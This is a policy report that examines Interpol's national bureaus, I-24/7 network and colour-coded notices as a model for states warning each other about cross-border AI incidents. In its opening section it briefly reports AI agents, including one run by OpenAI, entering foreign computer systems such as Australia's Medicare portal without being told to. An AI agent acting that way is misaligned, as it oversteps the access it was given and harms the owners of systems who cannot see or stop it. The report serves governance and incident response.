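# Interpol's 24/7 Network and Notices as a Model for International AI Alerts

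## What Interpol is, and what an AI alert channel has to do

The International Criminal Police Organization, or Interpol, is an intergovernmental body through which the police forces of 196 countries exchange information and ask each other for help. Its headquarters are in Lyon, France. It began in Vienna in 1923 under an earlier name. It had 20 member countries then, according to Interpol's *Five actions for a safer world*.

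Interpol runs a secure message network, keeps shared databases of things like fingerprints and stolen passports, and circulates alerts. Kaşlı, introducing a translation of Interpol's data rules, lists arrest, detention and search among the powers that the organization lacks. When an Interpol alert leads to an arrest, a national police officer makes it under national law. Interpol also lets police work directly with their counterparts in other countries, even when their governments have no diplomatic relations. That makes it an obvious place to look for ways that states, including rivals, might warn each other when an AI system does damage across a border.

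A central office for AI alerts would be exposed to its host government, as Interpol's was. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the Nazi government took control of the organization, and in 1942 its headquarters moved from Vienna to Berlin. Most member states withdrew their support. Officials from Belgium, France, Scandinavia, the United Kingdom and the United States revived it in 1946, and it adopted a new constitution and its present name in 1956.

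### The parts of the organization

Member countries govern Interpol through its General Assembly, which meets once a year for about four days. According to Interpol's *General Assembly*, each country represented has one vote, and resolutions need a simple or two-thirds majority depending on the subject. The Assembly also elects an Executive Committee to guide Interpol between sessions. Its 94th session ended in Hong Kong on 3 December 2026, and the city's police commissioner said 164 countries attended (*INTERPOL assembly closes in HK*, 2026).

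The General Secretariat is Interpol's permanent staff, who run the network and publish the alerts. Interpol's *General Secretariat* gives their number as about 1,200, a quarter of them police officers on loan from their home forces. They work in Arabic, English, French and Spanish. A Command and Coordination Centre, with offices in Lyon, Buenos Aires and Singapore, answers member countries at any hour.

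Each member country has a National Central Bureau (NCB) that sends and receives all of the country's Interpol communications. NCBs communicate with each other and the General Secretariat over a secure network called I-24/7. An NCB is usually part of the national police and is often close to the national police chief. According to Interpol's *National Central Bureaus (NCBs)*, most NCBs can trigger police action in their own countries, so a message to the bureau reaches someone who can act on it.

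Complaints go to the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files (CCF), an independent body. Any person or entity can ask the CCF for access to the data Interpol holds on them, or to have that data corrected or deleted.

### Notices, diffusions and their legal effect

Interpol's *Rules on the Processing of Data* are binding and cover what members may send, store and correct. The 2024 version distinguishes a request for international cooperation, which asks one or more members to carry out a specific action, from an international alert, which notifies them of "specific threats to public safety, persons and property" (Interpol, 2024). A Red Notice, which seeks a fugitive's arrest, is a request. A warning about an AI agent that has broken into a foreign computer system would have more in common with an alert.

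Requests and alerts can both travel in any of three forms.

| Form | Who sends it out | Who receives it | Copy in an Interpol police database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The General Secretariat, at the request of a national bureau or an approved international body, or on its own initiative | All members | Yes |
| Diffusion | A national bureau or an approved international body | The bureaus or international bodies that the sender chooses | Yes, at the moment of sending |
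| Message | A national bureau, or an approved international body with powers of investigation and prosecution | The bureaus or international bodies that the sender chooses | No, unless the sender indicates otherwise |

A notice is a colour-coded alert or request that the General Secretariat checks and publishes to every member. A diffusion uses a matching set of colours, but a national bureau sends it directly.

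The General Secretariat publishes a notice only if it complies with Interpol's Constitution and data rules. One ground for refusal is Article 3 of the Constitution, which forbids activities of a political, military, religious or racial character. The Notices and Diffusions Task Force, a unit of lawyers, police officers and other specialists, reviews requests for notices. It also reviews diffusions that seek a person's arrest, according to Interpol's *About Notices*.

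Other members cannot see a request for a Red Notice in Interpol's databases until the Task Force has authorized it. According to Interpol's *Compliance and review*, a wanted-person diffusion instead arrives by email at once, with a warning that the legal review is still open. Diffusions are therefore faster, but recipients can't be sure they will pass review. This tradeoff would be more severe for an AI channel, because software can act much faster than a fugitive can travel.

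None of these instruments compels anyone to act. A Red Notice is a request to police in other countries to locate a person and provisionally arrest them pending extradition or a similar step. It is based on an arrest warrant or court order from the requesting country. Interpol's *Red Notices* states that the notice is not an arrest warrant and that each member country decides what legal value to give it. The same notice can therefore lead to an arrest in one country and have no effect in another.

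Article 5 of the data rules divides responsibility along the same line. The bureau that supplies information is responsible for it and for the direct consequences of processing it, and must correct mistakes. The receiving country is responsible for what its own officers do based on it, and Interpol for its own unauthorized or incorrect use of the data. This division is probably a large part of why so many governments accept the system, since they give up no power over their own police by joining. But it also means that Interpol can't make a warning effective if a national bureau ignores it, because Interpol has no officers of its own to send.

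### AI incidents and AI alert channels

In this report, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it. The definition includes near misses because a developer may run the same system in many countries at once, so a failure caught in time in one country may be about to cause harm in another. An event counts whether or not anyone intended harm. The definition therefore covers a fraudster using a chatbot to write scam letters, as well as an AI agent (a program built on an AI model that takes actions on its own, such as running code or logging in to a website) entering a computer system that nobody told it to enter.

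An AI alert channel is a standing arrangement by which states warn each other of AI incidents that may cross borders. The offices, contact details and message format are in place before an emergency. A company's report to its own government or a researcher's entry in a public database may supply the content of a warning, but neither is a warning from one state to another.

The need for such a channel became concrete in 2026, when AI agents run by companies in one country entered computer systems in others. One case involved an agent of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In such incidents, the company that runs the agent can look up what it did and switch it off. The owner of the affected system can do neither, and may see only odd traffic, with no sign that an AI agent is behind it. Someone therefore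 has to get a warning across the border while it is still useful.

### What the channel has to do

Four tasks for an AI alert channel follow from that situation and from how Interpol works. The channel has to reach the right office in every relevant country at any hour. Its warnings have to be credible to rivals, contain technical detail that the recipient can use, and be correctable when they are wrong. This list is an inference from Interpol's design, not an official standard, and someone starting from another model might draw it up differently.

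Reaching the right office is fairly easy for police, because every country has a police force with a chief, and the NCB is usually close to that chief. AI has no equivalent office that exists in every country. Depending on the country, a warning might need to go to a cybersecurity agency, a technical institute, a ministry or the police, and for an incident at a hospital it might need to go to a health regulator. An AI alert channel would have to make each government choose one office in advance and staff it through the night. To act on an alert the same night, that office would also need the standing that most NCBs have in their own countries, or at least a quick route to someone who can order a network operator to block an intruder or a company to stop an agent.

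Getting rivals to believe each other's warnings is harder. A government that receives a warning from an adversary has reason to wonder whether the adversary is shifting blame, trying to provoke a reaction that would reveal weak defences, or trying to get a competitor's product shut down. Several features of Interpol's design are relevant to this distrust. The neutrality clause keeps out openly political requests, at least on paper, and a central staff checks the more intrusive ones. Article 7 of the data rules also leaves each bureau in control of its own data, so it can take part and still restrict who has access.

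There is some evidence that rivals stay in the system. Over the past several years, roughly a dozen Western governments, including the United States and Britain, have suspended extradition and legal-assistance treaties with Hong Kong. *Beyond geopolitical divides* (2026), an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, reports that representatives of the United States and its closest intelligence partners nevertheless attended the 2026 meeting there. The newspaper has an interest in the city's standing, but the delegations' attendance is still evidence that states will keep a channel open during a dispute. It does not show whether they act on a particular warning from the other side.

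Police settled long ago what a warning about a person should contain. A Red Notice gives the wanted person's name, date of birth, nationality, and hair and eye colour, with photographs and fingerprints if available, and an officer at an airport desk needs little more. An AI agent has no physical features to describe, and several copies of it may be running at once. A recipient would want to know which system was involved and who operates it, what it did and when, which accounts and network addresses it used, whether it is still active, and how to recognize and block it. Most of these details would come from the company's own records. Interpol's rules allow companies to supply data once they have an agreement with the organization, but the system developed around facts that police collect themselves. A precise account of how an agent got into one system can also show criminals how to get into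 others, and may reveal trade secrets.

Early warnings will sometimes be wrong, because the people who send them cannot wait for a full investigation. They may blame the wrong company's model or mistake a human intruder for an AI agent. When Interpol finds that a notice or diffusion no longer complies with its rules, it cancels the item, informs all member countries and asks them to remove the information from their national databases. Article 5 obliges the recipients to update their records as soon as they learn of a change or deletion. But the copies are held in up to 196 national systems, and Interpol can only ask for their removal. An AI channel would have the same weakness. It would also need a body like the CCF, which takes requests from entities as well as individuals, because the party harmed by a false AI alert could well be a company whose customers have cut it off.

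Whether states should hand AI alerts to Interpol itself is a separate question from how Interpol is designed, and its data rules give some reason for doubt. They define "data" as information about ordinary-law crimes, missing persons and unidentified bodies, and the purpose closest to an alert is to warn of something "related to criminal activities". That wording covers a break-in by a person who uses an AI agent as a tool, but it fits badly, if at all, when an agent strays into a foreign system with no criminal behind it. This is a reading of the definitions, not a ruling by Interpol. Interpol already works on AI, mainly as something that criminals use. The Standard's *Interpol warns AI fuels scams and terror as members back misuse resolution* (2026) reported that members at the Hong Kong session voted 106 to one for a resolution on AI in crime and terrorism. A government could support that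 resolution and still want warnings about accidents to go through another office.

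## The I-24/7 network: how a message passes between 196 national bureaus

Suppose a detective in Oslo learns late on a Friday night that a man she suspects of abducting a child is on a flight to Bangkok. Her request for help would follow the usual route of a police message through Interpol.

The detective calls Norway's NCB rather than writing to the Thai police herself. An officer there checks the details and types a message to the Thai bureau. The officer may add the bureau of a country where the man could change planes, and decides whether to copy the General Secretariat. I-24/7 delivers the message within seconds.

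By then it is early Saturday morning in Thailand. An officer at the Thai bureau has to read the message, work out what the Norwegians want and find the people who can do it, in this case the immigration police at the airport. The police decide under Thai law whether to stop the man, question him or only record where he goes. Their answer goes back through the Thai bureau, the network and the Norwegian bureau to the detective.

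Almost all of the delay in this chain comes from people. Someone at each bureau has to be awake, understand the message and know whom to call. The bureaus have about eleven hours to do this before the plane lands.

### The bureaus

Members agreed in 1927 that each would set up a central contact point within its police, according to Interpol's *Our history*. These contact points became the NCBs. Each country staffs its own bureau, mostly with police officers, and decides which agency houses it. Germany's is in the Federal Criminal Police Office, Britain's in the National Crime Agency and India's in the Central Bureau of Investigation, while the American bureau belongs to the Justice Department. The staff are national officials, so Interpol can't discipline a slow duty officer or replace the head of a bureau.

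A bureau is useful to foreign investigators mainly because it knows its own country. *The World's Top Cop*, Paine's profile of Ronald Noble, who became Interpol's Secretary General in November 2000, uses the United States as an example. The country has thousands of law enforcement agencies, and the bureau in Washington can put a foreign investigator in touch with any of them, so the investigator doesn't need to know whether a case belongs to the FBI or to a county sheriff. An office for AI alerts would need similar knowledge of its own country's hospitals, power companies and cloud providers, as well as its government agencies.

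Bureaus do not take requests from the public. According to Interpol, anyone with information about an international case should go to the local or national police, who then contact the bureau. Under the same rule, a company that found its own AI agent inside a foreign computer system would first have to explain the problem to a police officer. That could easily take longer than the rest of the message's route, so an AI channel would probably need to let companies report directly to the national office.

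### The Command and Coordination Centre

If the bureau in Bangkok doesn't answer, the Norwegian bureau can turn to the Command and Coordination Centre, the General Secretariat's round-the-clock duty office. Interpol's *Command and Coordination Centre* describes the office as the first point of contact for any country that urgently needs help from the General Secretariat or from another country. Its staff sort incoming messages, search the databases on a bureau's behalf and help police work across languages and time zones. Although they can press the Thai bureau for a reply, they have no power to send a Thai officer to the arrivals gate.

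Interpol's three operations rooms, in Lyon, Singapore and Buenos Aires, hand work over to one another (Interpol, 2025). A case opened in the evening in Singapore can continue in Lyon, where it is early afternoon. The three rooms form one centre, which can reply in any of Interpol's four languages. Outside office hours, the centre also publishes urgent notices and arranges their translation, coordinating with the lawyers and police officers who check them.

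The tsunami of 26 December 2004, which killed more than 200,000 people, shows why a standing duty office is useful. It struck on a Sunday, the day after Christmas. According to Interpol's *Annual Activity Report 2004*, the centre alerted the General Secretariat's leadership after the first reports of the earthquake, and Interpol then began its largest effort yet to coordinate victim identification teams. Much of that work took months, but the countries involved did not have to spend the first days finding out whom to call.

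The centre can also send a team of specialists to a country after a serious incident, if the country accepts the offer. Interpol made many such offers that year, according to the same report. Teams went to Spain after the Madrid train bombings, to Uzbekistan and to Bangladesh. An AI channel could copy this arrangement, but it would need technical staff on every shift who could explain a server log to an affected hospital as well as forward it.

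### How Interpol came to work at night

In the 1920s, members sent each other telegrams in Morse code. Interpol opened a radio network in 1935, which was the first telecommunications system solely for criminal police, according to Interpol's own history. By the end of the century the bureaus were using X.400, an electronic mail standard that predates the widespread use of internet email. Some countries never managed to connect to the old network.

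Messages that reached headquarters outside office hours had to wait. Paine writes that Interpol worked from nine to five, five days a week, when Noble took over. Noble told CBS News that a request sent at five on a Friday would get no response until Monday morning. He also told The Independent that he visited Lyon on the day in 1998 when terrorists bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, and that the staff treated it like any other day. Nelson (1999) of the Los Angeles Times mentioned the organization's "bankers' hours" before Noble had moved into his office.

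These accounts all come from interviews with Noble or profiles of him, and he had an interest in making the old Interpol look inactive. Workload figures support him, though. According to Interpol's *2002 Activity Report*, 36% of criminal data processing in the first full year of round-the-clock work took place at night, at weekends or on public holidays, when the Lyon office would previously have been closed.

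According to Paine, Noble had already planned to start 24-hour service on 17 September 2001, and brought the date forward when the planes hit the World Trade Center on 11 September. The change is usually attributed to the attacks, including in Interpol's report for 2001 and the International Peace Institute's *International Criminal Police Organization (INTERPOL)*. The attacks did give the new centre its first work. In three months it handled 1,500 incoming messages from 70 countries, as well as 30 lists of more than a hundred names each that bureaus wanted checked urgently against Interpol's records.

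Interpol had spent months preparing to open at night, which probably helped a good deal when it did so within hours. Governments that waited for a serious AI incident before hiring night staff would not have that advantage.

The new network took longer to set up than the new hours, because every bureau needed equipment and a connection. Paine reports that as of September 2001, only 40 member countries could open Interpol's website from their bureaus. ATLAS, an earlier attempt to modernize communications, had run into trouble that year over how to divide responsibility between Interpol and its contractor.

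Interpol's history dates I-24/7 to 2002, while Interpol's *2003 Activity Report* says the roll-out to members began in January 2003. Associated Press (2003) counted 78 connected countries that October. The number reached 84 by the end of 2003 and 131 a year later. About 40 African countries lacked the infrastructure to connect, and Interpol planned a satellite system for them. In 2008 Interpol said the network connected all 186 of its members.

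I-24/7 was also much cheaper than the system it replaced. Communications and maintenance cost one million euros in 2004, compared with 3.4 million in 2002. A secure network for AI alerts would probably cost little compared with keeping a competent person on duty every night in each country.

### The technology and the databases

I-24/7 runs over the internet. According to Interpol's 2003 report, it used a virtual private network, which is an encrypted connection across public lines, and an encryption method called 3DES. Interpol has presumably replaced 3DES, because security specialists now consider it too weak. Each country controls its own passwords. Users must follow a Security Charter, which the General Assembly approved in October 2003 (Interpol, 2003). A National Security Officer in each bureau oversees the procedures.

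In 2004 Interpol also installed back-up lines from independent internet providers. A network for AI alerts would have an extra reason to install them, since an AI incident could disrupt the internet connections that carry the warning.

The same connection gives bureaus access to Interpol's databases, including those of wanted people, fingerprints, DNA profiles, stolen passports and stolen vehicles. Interpol had 19 databases in 2024, according to Interpol (2024), and they held 156 million records in 2026, according to The Standard. An officer who types in a passport number gets an answer in seconds, without waiting for a reply from the country that reported the passport stolen. If a search produces a match, the bureaus concerned have to verify it and agree on what to do. Countries can also open their national databases to each other through I-24/7, and a bureau can ask to be told when another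 country searches its data.

An AI channel would use both searches and messages. States could keep a shared database of network addresses and account names that misbehaving agents had used, and a hospital's security software could check it automatically at any hour. But the first report of a new kind of incident would not match anything in the database, so one person would have to write a message and another would have to read it.

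A database is also more useful to a border guard if she can search it herself. In 2002, Interpol was already planning to extend I-24/7 to border checkpoints and to officers in the field. By the end of 2004, bureaus in more than 40 countries were planning or building connections for other law enforcement users. Each bureau sets the level of access for these users. Yet in April 2024, the heads of the bureaus were still calling for wider access at border control points and for specialized police units. Interpol can connect a bureau, but each government has to pay for and maintain the connections inside its own country.

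### Who can read the messages

Most messages go from one bureau to another, and the sender chooses whether to copy the General Secretariat. In 2003 the General Secretariat received just over a quarter of the traffic, even after a campaign to get bureaus to share more.

Interpol has since restricted what its central bodies can read. *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026) explains that the General Assembly added a rule in 2024 that bars the General Secretariat from the direct message system. In 2025 it adopted a similar rule for the CCF, the body that hears complaints. The CCF can look at direct messages only if it becomes aware of a possible violation or a recipient authorizes it. The paper argues that direct messages are now effectively free from oversight, which suits governments that want to get around Interpol's checks.

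This privacy lets a bureau write more freely about a live investigation, because staff in Lyon, many of them on loan from other countries' police, can't read the message. For AI incidents, though, it would also make related reports harder to connect, in addition to the risk of abuse. If three countries each told one neighbour about the same malfunctioning agent, nobody at the central office would know that the reports were related. An AI channel might therefore require countries to send the central office a copy of every incident report, perhaps without the victim's name.

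### Free text and Nexus

Bureaus have long written their messages as free text, much like email, and this format doesn't prevent an officer from leaving out a flight number. In the Oslo case, the Thai bureau would then have to write back and ask for it while the plane was flying to Bangkok.

According to Interpol's *NEXUS*, most bureaus have to sort and forward their messages by hand. Information sometimes gets lost, replies come late, and typing errors can spoil the follow-up to a match. Poor connections worsen these problems in some countries. Interpol does not say how often this happens, but it has little reason to exaggerate faults in its own network.

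Interpol is now introducing a platform called Nexus, which replaces free text with structured messages that have a separate field for each kind of information. Cyril Gout, Interpol's Acting Executive Director for Investigation Support, said in an interview published by Interpol (2026) that Nexus flags how urgent a message is, tracks responses and issues alerts. It can also answer some routine questions automatically and connect a message to earlier ones on the same subject. Gout said that Nexus can immediately check messages against Interpol's databases, but later in the interview he described such checks as something for the medium term, so this function may not be ready.

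The first bureaus are already using Nexus, and Interpol aims to have all 196 members on it by the end of 2027. That date is ambitious, given that I-24/7 had reached 72% of the membership two years after its roll-out began. The bureaus already have a secure network, and Nexus runs in a web browser, which should make adoption easier. But officers still have to learn it, and countries that want to link it to their own case files will have to adapt their systems. Until every bureau has switched, an urgent message may have to pass between one that uses the new format and one that does not.

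Interpol is also adding AI to the platform. Gout mentions language models, text recognition and translation. Stock, then Secretary General, had already told the 2024 General Assembly about an automated platform for translating police messages securely. Translation would help in a case like the one in Oslo, where neither side's language is one of Interpol's four official languages.

Red Notice Monitor, a website run by lawyers who challenge Interpol alerts for their clients, is sceptical of the AI tools. It points out that language models sometimes invent answers, doubts that Interpol can ensure automatic summaries comply with its data rules, and warns that the tools will be expensive to keep up to date. It cites as a precedent ID-Art, an Interpol app for identifying stolen art, which launched in 2021 and had gone a year without an update by late 2025.

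One neglected app is weak evidence about a system that every bureau is supposed to use. The worry about summaries is more serious, because omitting a single "not" could send an officer after the wrong person. The most useful parts of Nexus for an AI channel don't depend on language models. A form could have a separate field for each detail that a recipient needs about an agent, so that a blank field would immediately show what the sender did not know. The form would also need room for free text, since the most important incidents may be ones its designers did not foresee.

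### How many messages the network carries

Interpol's figures for its message traffic conflict. The Nexus project page gives more than 28 million free-text messages a year, which Bromund and colleagues trace to 2021. In the 2026 interview, Gout gives a figure of up to 20 million messages a day, which would be about 7.3 billion a year.

Database searches are a likely explanation. Al Defaiya's *Global INTERPOL Conference Addresses ‘New Century of Criminal Threats’* (2022) reported that police searched Interpol's databases more than 20 million times a day. The Standard reports 9 billion searches for 2025, a figure from a speech by the current Secretary General. The daily averages in this table are calculated from the annual figures.

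| Year | What the source counts | Figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Messages | 3 million a year | about 8,000 |
| 2004 | Messages | 6.7 million a year | about 18,000 |
| 2021 | Free-text messages | more than 28 million a year | about 77,000 |
| 2022 | Database searches | more than 20 million a day | more than 20 million |
| 2025 | Database searches | 9 billion a year | about 25 million |
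| 2026 | "Messages" | up to 20 million a day | up to 20 million |

Message traffic grew about fourfold between 2004 and 2021. To reach 20 million a day by 2026, it would have had to grow another 260-fold in five years. Each bureau would be handling around 100,000 messages a day, compared with about 390 at the older figure of 28 million a year. Gout was therefore most likely counting database searches or all electronic traffic, although Interpol has not confirmed this. The older figure is the better guide to how much people write to each other.

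An average of 390 messages a day is a lot for a small office that sorts them by hand. An urgent warning about an AI agent would arrive among routine questions about stolen cars and old convictions, which is a reason to give AI alerts an urgency flag or a separate inbox.

### Rivals, absentees and slow bureaus

The United States, China and Russia all have bureaus on I-24/7, as do India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. The US and Iranian bureaus can write to each other even though their countries have had no diplomatic relations since 1980.

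National bureaus can share a network without sharing much information. After the attacks of September 2001, Noveck of the Associated Press cited critics who thought Interpol was too big to play a vital part against terrorism. Paine points out that police are often reluctant to share intelligence even with other agencies in their own country. I-24/7 eases this problem by letting a bureau choose who receives each message, so the Norwegian request goes to Bangkok and not to Moscow. But a warning meant for every bureau has to leave out anything the sender wouldn't want a rival to read.

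Interpol's membership covers nearly every state, and its General Assembly admitted Palau in 2023, as Red Notice Monitor reported. The most conspicuous absentees are Taiwan, which has been outside Interpol since the People's Republic of China joined in 1984, and North Korea, which has never been a member. Taiwan's absence would be a practical problem for AI alerts because it has a large technology industry and many computer systems that an agent could enter. Warnings to or from its authorities would have to go by another route. An AI channel that copied Interpol's membership would have the same gap, and China would probably object to any attempt to close it.

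Members that belong to the network but answer late or not at all are harder to count. The most direct public evidence dates from 2001, when eleven European countries, including Germany, Russia and Ukraine, assessed their own bureaus against Interpol's service standards. According to Interpol's report for that year, some bureaus met all the standards, but others found this difficult or even impossible without outside help. The report covers factors such as staff numbers, premises, technical support, the size of the country and the bureau's standing within its government, but it does not identify the bureaus that fell short.

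Interpol has revised what it expects of bureaus several times since. In 2004 the General Assembly added standards on the bureaus' position and status, security, integrity and implementation (Interpol, 2004). Interpol's *National Central Bureau Quality Standards* (2018) replaced these with new standards on the bureaus' status, functions, capabilities and operating rules. Under the resolution, each bureau assesses itself online once a year. The General Secretariat analyses the results, visits struggling bureaus and tries to find them help, including from other members. In 2026 the General Assembly endorsed another revision, according to *INTERPOL assembly closes in HK*, which gives no details of the changes.

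The 2018 resolution does not penalize bureaus that fall short or require the results to be published. It also relies on bureaus to report their own weaknesses, and a bureau that ignores its messages may be just as careless with a questionnaire. Publishing the results might only make weak bureaus less honest, but a government that sends an urgent warning needs to know which bureaus are likely to answer.

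Nexus tracks replies, so it may produce better evidence of how long each bureau takes to respond. An AI channel could collect the same information from its first week by sending every national office an unannounced test message at night and recording when a person replied.

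## The notices: what each colour means and how one is published

A bureau that wants help from police everywhere, not just the few it would write to over I-24/7, asks the General Secretariat for a notice. The colour indicates what kind of help the bureau wants. Interpol has eight colours, plus a Special Notice for people and organizations under United Nations sanctions.

Besides national bureaus, the International Criminal Court and other international tribunals can request notices for people wanted for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, and the UN can request them to help carry out its sanctions, according to Interpol's page on notices.

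| Notice | Purpose | What the receiving police should do | Published in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Find a wanted person so that a country can seek extradition | Locate the person and, if national law allows, arrest them or restrict their movement | 15,548 |
| Blue | Locate, identify or learn more about a person of interest in an investigation | Send back what they know about the person | 4,078 |
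| Yellow | Find a missing person, or identify someone who can't identify themselves | Look for the missing person, or help establish who the found person is | 3,345 |
| Green | Warn about the criminal activities of a person who may threaten public safety | Take suitable measures under national law | 561 |
| Black | Identify a dead body | Compare the photograph, fingerprints or DNA with their own records | 211 |
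| Purple | Share or seek information about criminals' methods, objects, devices and hiding places | Watch for the method and report similar offences | 68 |
| Orange | Warn of an imminent threat from an event, person, object or process | Take suitable measures under national law | 43 |
| Silver | Trace criminal assets | Search national databases for the person's assets and report them | None (pilot began in 2025) |
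| UN Security Council Special Notice | Announce that a person or organization is under UN sanctions | Help enforce the asset freeze, travel ban or arms embargo | 23 |

The counts are Interpol's, but some copies of the series put the Yellow, Blue, Black and Green counts under the wrong colours from 2017 onwards. The table therefore assigns these four in the order in which Interpol lists its notices. This is an inference, but the labels in those copies would mean that Yellow Notices fell from 2,675 in 2016 to 130 in 2017, which is hard to believe.

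### The colour is not a danger level

Interpol's colours don't rank notices from most dangerous (red) to safest (green). A Yellow Notice for a child whose life is at risk may involve more danger than a Red Notice for an accountant who has never hurt anyone. Orange is the only colour whose conditions require an imminent threat to public safety. Once the threat is no longer imminent, the General Secretariat can replace an Orange Notice with one of another colour.

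The recipient of an AI alert would need to know both what to do and how soon. A hospital might have to block an agent within minutes, or only check last month's records for traces of it. An AI channel that borrowed Interpol's colours would therefore need a separate field for severity.

About two-thirds of the notices in 2024 were Red. Orange and Purple Notices, which are most like a warning about an AI system, made up 111 of almost 23,900, or fewer than one in 200. Most of Interpol's experience with notices therefore concerns people police want to find, and less of it may apply to AI than the size of the system suggests.

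### From arrest warrant to Red Notice

The warrant behind a Red Notice doesn't have to come from a judge, but if it doesn't, Interpol's data rules require that the country's law allow an appeal to a court. The country's Interpol bureau must also consult the authorities responsible for extradition and give an assurance that the country will seek extradition if police abroad arrest the person. Without that assurance, a government could have its citizens locked up in other countries and then never seek their extradition.

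The offence must be a serious ordinary-law crime, which roughly means a serious crime that is not political, military, religious or racial in character. Article 83 of the rules also excludes family and private matters, and offences that are controversial because cultural norms differ between countries. It excludes breaches of administrative rules and private disputes unless they are linked to serious or organized crime.

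If a country wants to put the person on trial, the offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least two years in prison. If a court has already convicted the person, the sentence must be at least six months, or the person must have at least six months left to serve. An embezzler who faces up to five years would qualify, while a shoplifter who faces at most one year normally would not. The General Secretariat can waive the limits on the offence and the penalty if it considers a case particularly important for police cooperation.

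The request then needs enough detail for an officer to recognize the right person. The bureau can provide a full name, sex and at least a year of birth, together with a physical description, fingerprints, a DNA profile or identity document details. Alternatively, it can provide a good photograph with additional information, such as an alias or a parent's name. It must also summarize the alleged crime, including where and when it happened, and give the charge, the law, the penalty and a reference to the warrant.

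A red notice is not evidence that the person committed the crime. Reviewers in Lyon work mainly from the requesting country's account, and the rules ask for a copy of the warrant only "whenever possible". An AI alert could include a log of the agent's actions, which is closer to evidence than a police summary. But the reviewers would have to establish that the log is genuine, and the company that holds the original might be in a country that disputes the alert.

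The Notices and Diffusions Task Force screens the request next. According to Interpol's description, software flags possible problems, and staff consider the political situation in the countries involved, such as a recent change of power. They also look for signs that the person is a refugee or a political activist. If doubts remain, they ask the requesting bureau for more information or ask another country whether it has already refused to extradite the person. The Task Force then authorizes or denies the request, and explains any denial to the bureau.

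If the General Secretariat denies a request only because it lacks information, the bureau can supply what is missing. The General Secretariat can also suggest another colour, so a bureau that can't meet the conditions for a Red Notice might get a Blue one. If the request violates the neutrality rule in Article 3 of Interpol's Constitution, or the human rights clause in Article 2, all cooperation on it through Interpol must stop, though the country can still pursue the person through other channels.

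Article 74 of the data rules requires the General Secretariat to publish compliant notices "as soon as possible" but sets no deadline. That suits fugitive cases, where a careful review may justify a week's delay. An AI channel would need a deadline, perhaps an hour for the first check, and enough qualified reviewers to meet it.

On the day of publication, the General Secretariat informs every bureau and makes the notice searchable. It also translates the notice into Interpol's working languages. Each bureau must then forward the contents to the relevant authorities in its country. Most notices are restricted to police use, but Interpol can put an extract on its public website if the requesting country wishes.

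If police find the person, they must tell the requesting bureau and the General Secretariat at once. Many members treat the notice as a valid request for provisional arrest, according to Interpol's *International Notices system* (2025), and several extradition treaties recognize Interpol as a channel for such requests. Police are supposed to check with the requesting bureau that the information is still accurate before arresting anyone, but Article 63 lets them arrest the person before or during this check if national law permits.

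The same order would make sense for many AI alerts. A network operator could block an agent's access immediately and call the sender afterwards, because it can restore access within seconds if the alert was wrong, whereas a person who was wrongly arrested can't get back the time spent in a cell. But some AI alerts would involve measures that are hard to reverse, such as switching off a system on which patients depend, and the operator would need to check with the sender before taking those.

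### Renewal and expiry

A notice expires unless the bureau renews it. Interpol's Executive Committee sets a maximum retention period, typically no more than five years, according to *INTERPOL's data processing safeguards*, a guide by the Australian law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis. At least six months before the period ends, the General Secretariat asks the bureau whether it still needs the data. If the bureau gives reasons for keeping the data, it can renew them for up to the same period. If it doesn't answer, the system deletes the data automatically.

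Article 50 does not limit how many times a bureau can renew a notice, so a government can keep one in force for decades as long as the notice still meets the conditions.

A bureau must withdraw its request if police have found the person and the notice has served its purpose, or if it no longer wants the notice. It can also suspend the request for up to six months. The General Secretariat can cancel a notice on its own initiative if the requesting country learns where the fugitive is, does nothing and can't reasonably explain why.

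Automatic deletion would be useful for AI alerts, but five years would be far too long for many of the details. An agent may stop using a network address within hours, and recipients who still block that address a week later may be blocking a harmless customer. It would be better for addresses to expire after a few days unless the sender renewed them, while the description of how the agent got in could stay available for years.

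### What a warning has to contain

The other colours have conditions that match their purposes. A Black Notice needs only a photograph, fingerprints or a DNA profile. For a Green Notice, a law enforcement authority or an international body must have assessed the person as a possible threat. The assessment can rest on earlier convictions or on "other reasonable grounds", so police can issue a worldwide warning about someone who has never been convicted.

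A Purple Notice can be published after an investigation has ended only if police know the criminal method in detail, the method is complex or differs from known methods for similar crimes, and the notice is meant to prevent more offences. If the investigation is still open, the offences must be serious.

An Orange Notice about an object, an event or a criminal method requires a national law enforcement authority to assess the threat as imminent. A company or a government's AI institute couldn't meet this condition by itself, even if it understood the danger much better than the police did. It would first have to persuade a police force to adopt its assessment, which would take time.

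Article 77 bars the General Secretariat from publishing any notice that could prejudice the interests of Interpol or its members, which could be a further problem for AI alerts. Most fugitives have no government that wants to protect them, but an AI alert might name one of a country's most valuable companies, and that country could argue that publication would harm its interests. Interpol might interpret the clause more narrowly. An AI channel's rules should state that commercial embarrassment is not a reason to withhold a warning.

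### Diffusions, and who sees a request before the review ends

A bureau that requests a notice has to let every other bureau see the information in it. If it wants to exclude some of them, it must use a diffusion. Under Article 99, bureaus must also use diffusions for requests that don't justify or qualify for a notice. A diffusion has to meet only the general conditions for recording data in Interpol's databases.

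Diffusions are therefore useful when a country has a strong case but wants to keep it from the fugitive's friends in another government, or when its case is too weak for a notice. AI alerts would often need similarly restricted circulation because of the technical detail they contain.

The Task Force reviews notices and diffusions alike, but what other countries can see in the meantime depends on the type.

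| Type | What other bureaus can see before the review ends |
|---|---|
| Red Notice | Nothing |
| Wanted-person diffusion | The chosen bureaus get an email that warns them of the pending review; nobody can find the request in the databases |
| Most other notices and diffusions | The information is already in the databases, with a warning that the review is incomplete |

If the Task Force denies a diffusion that has already gone out, Interpol has to recall it as it would a cancelled notice. For the types in the last row, the Task Force can hide the information as soon as it has doubts.

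An Orange Notice falls into that last row, so bureaus can read the warning while reviewers are still checking it. Interpol doesn't explain why it treats the colours differently, but it's probably because a Red Notice can lead to someone being imprisoned. An AI channel could divide its alerts the same way. A request to watch for certain signs could go out at once with a warning label, while a request to cut off a company's service could wait for review.

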